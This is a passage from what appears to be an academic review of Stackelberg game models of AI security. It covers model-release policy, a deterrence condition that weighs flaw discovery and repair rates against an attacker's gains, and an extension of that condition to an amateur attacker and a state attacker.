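Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limitations: unknown payoffs, the difficulty of learning about attackers from a few records of misuse, and attackers who see only part of the defence. They argue that it is conservative to assume the attacker sees the whole defence. That is true when the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, but it can fail when the attacker has other goals, as in the two-target example, where the state did more damage when it could not see the plan.

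*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes an AI developer the leader, which commits to a policy for releasing a new model. A defender and an attacker, who both get their abilities from that model, then compete over software flaws. The paper studies how the developer should balance its income against everyone's security.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how much a company should spend on finding and repairing flaws in an AI system. The attacker sees the spending and decides how hard to search for a flaw. It gives up if:

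**discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity ÷ cost of searching**

The discovery rate is how fast the defender finds flaws before anyone exploits them, and the repair rate is how fast the defender ends a break-in. The value of access is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system, so faster repair can deter an attack by reducing what the attacker gains from a break-in. Majumdar and Chavan also find that full deterrence can cost more than it saves, in which case the company should accept some risk.

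Majumdar and Chavan's model has one attacker, whose payoffs the defender knows. Suppose instead that there are two, an amateur and a state, and that access is worth 100 times as much to the state, with everything else equal. By their formula, a company that spends just enough to deter the amateur would still face a 90% chance that the state gets in. To deter the state as well, the company would have to make the product of its rates of finding flaws and repairing break-ins 100 times larger, for instance by doing each ten times as fast. Whether that is worth the money depends on the probability that the attacker is a state, which the model does not include.
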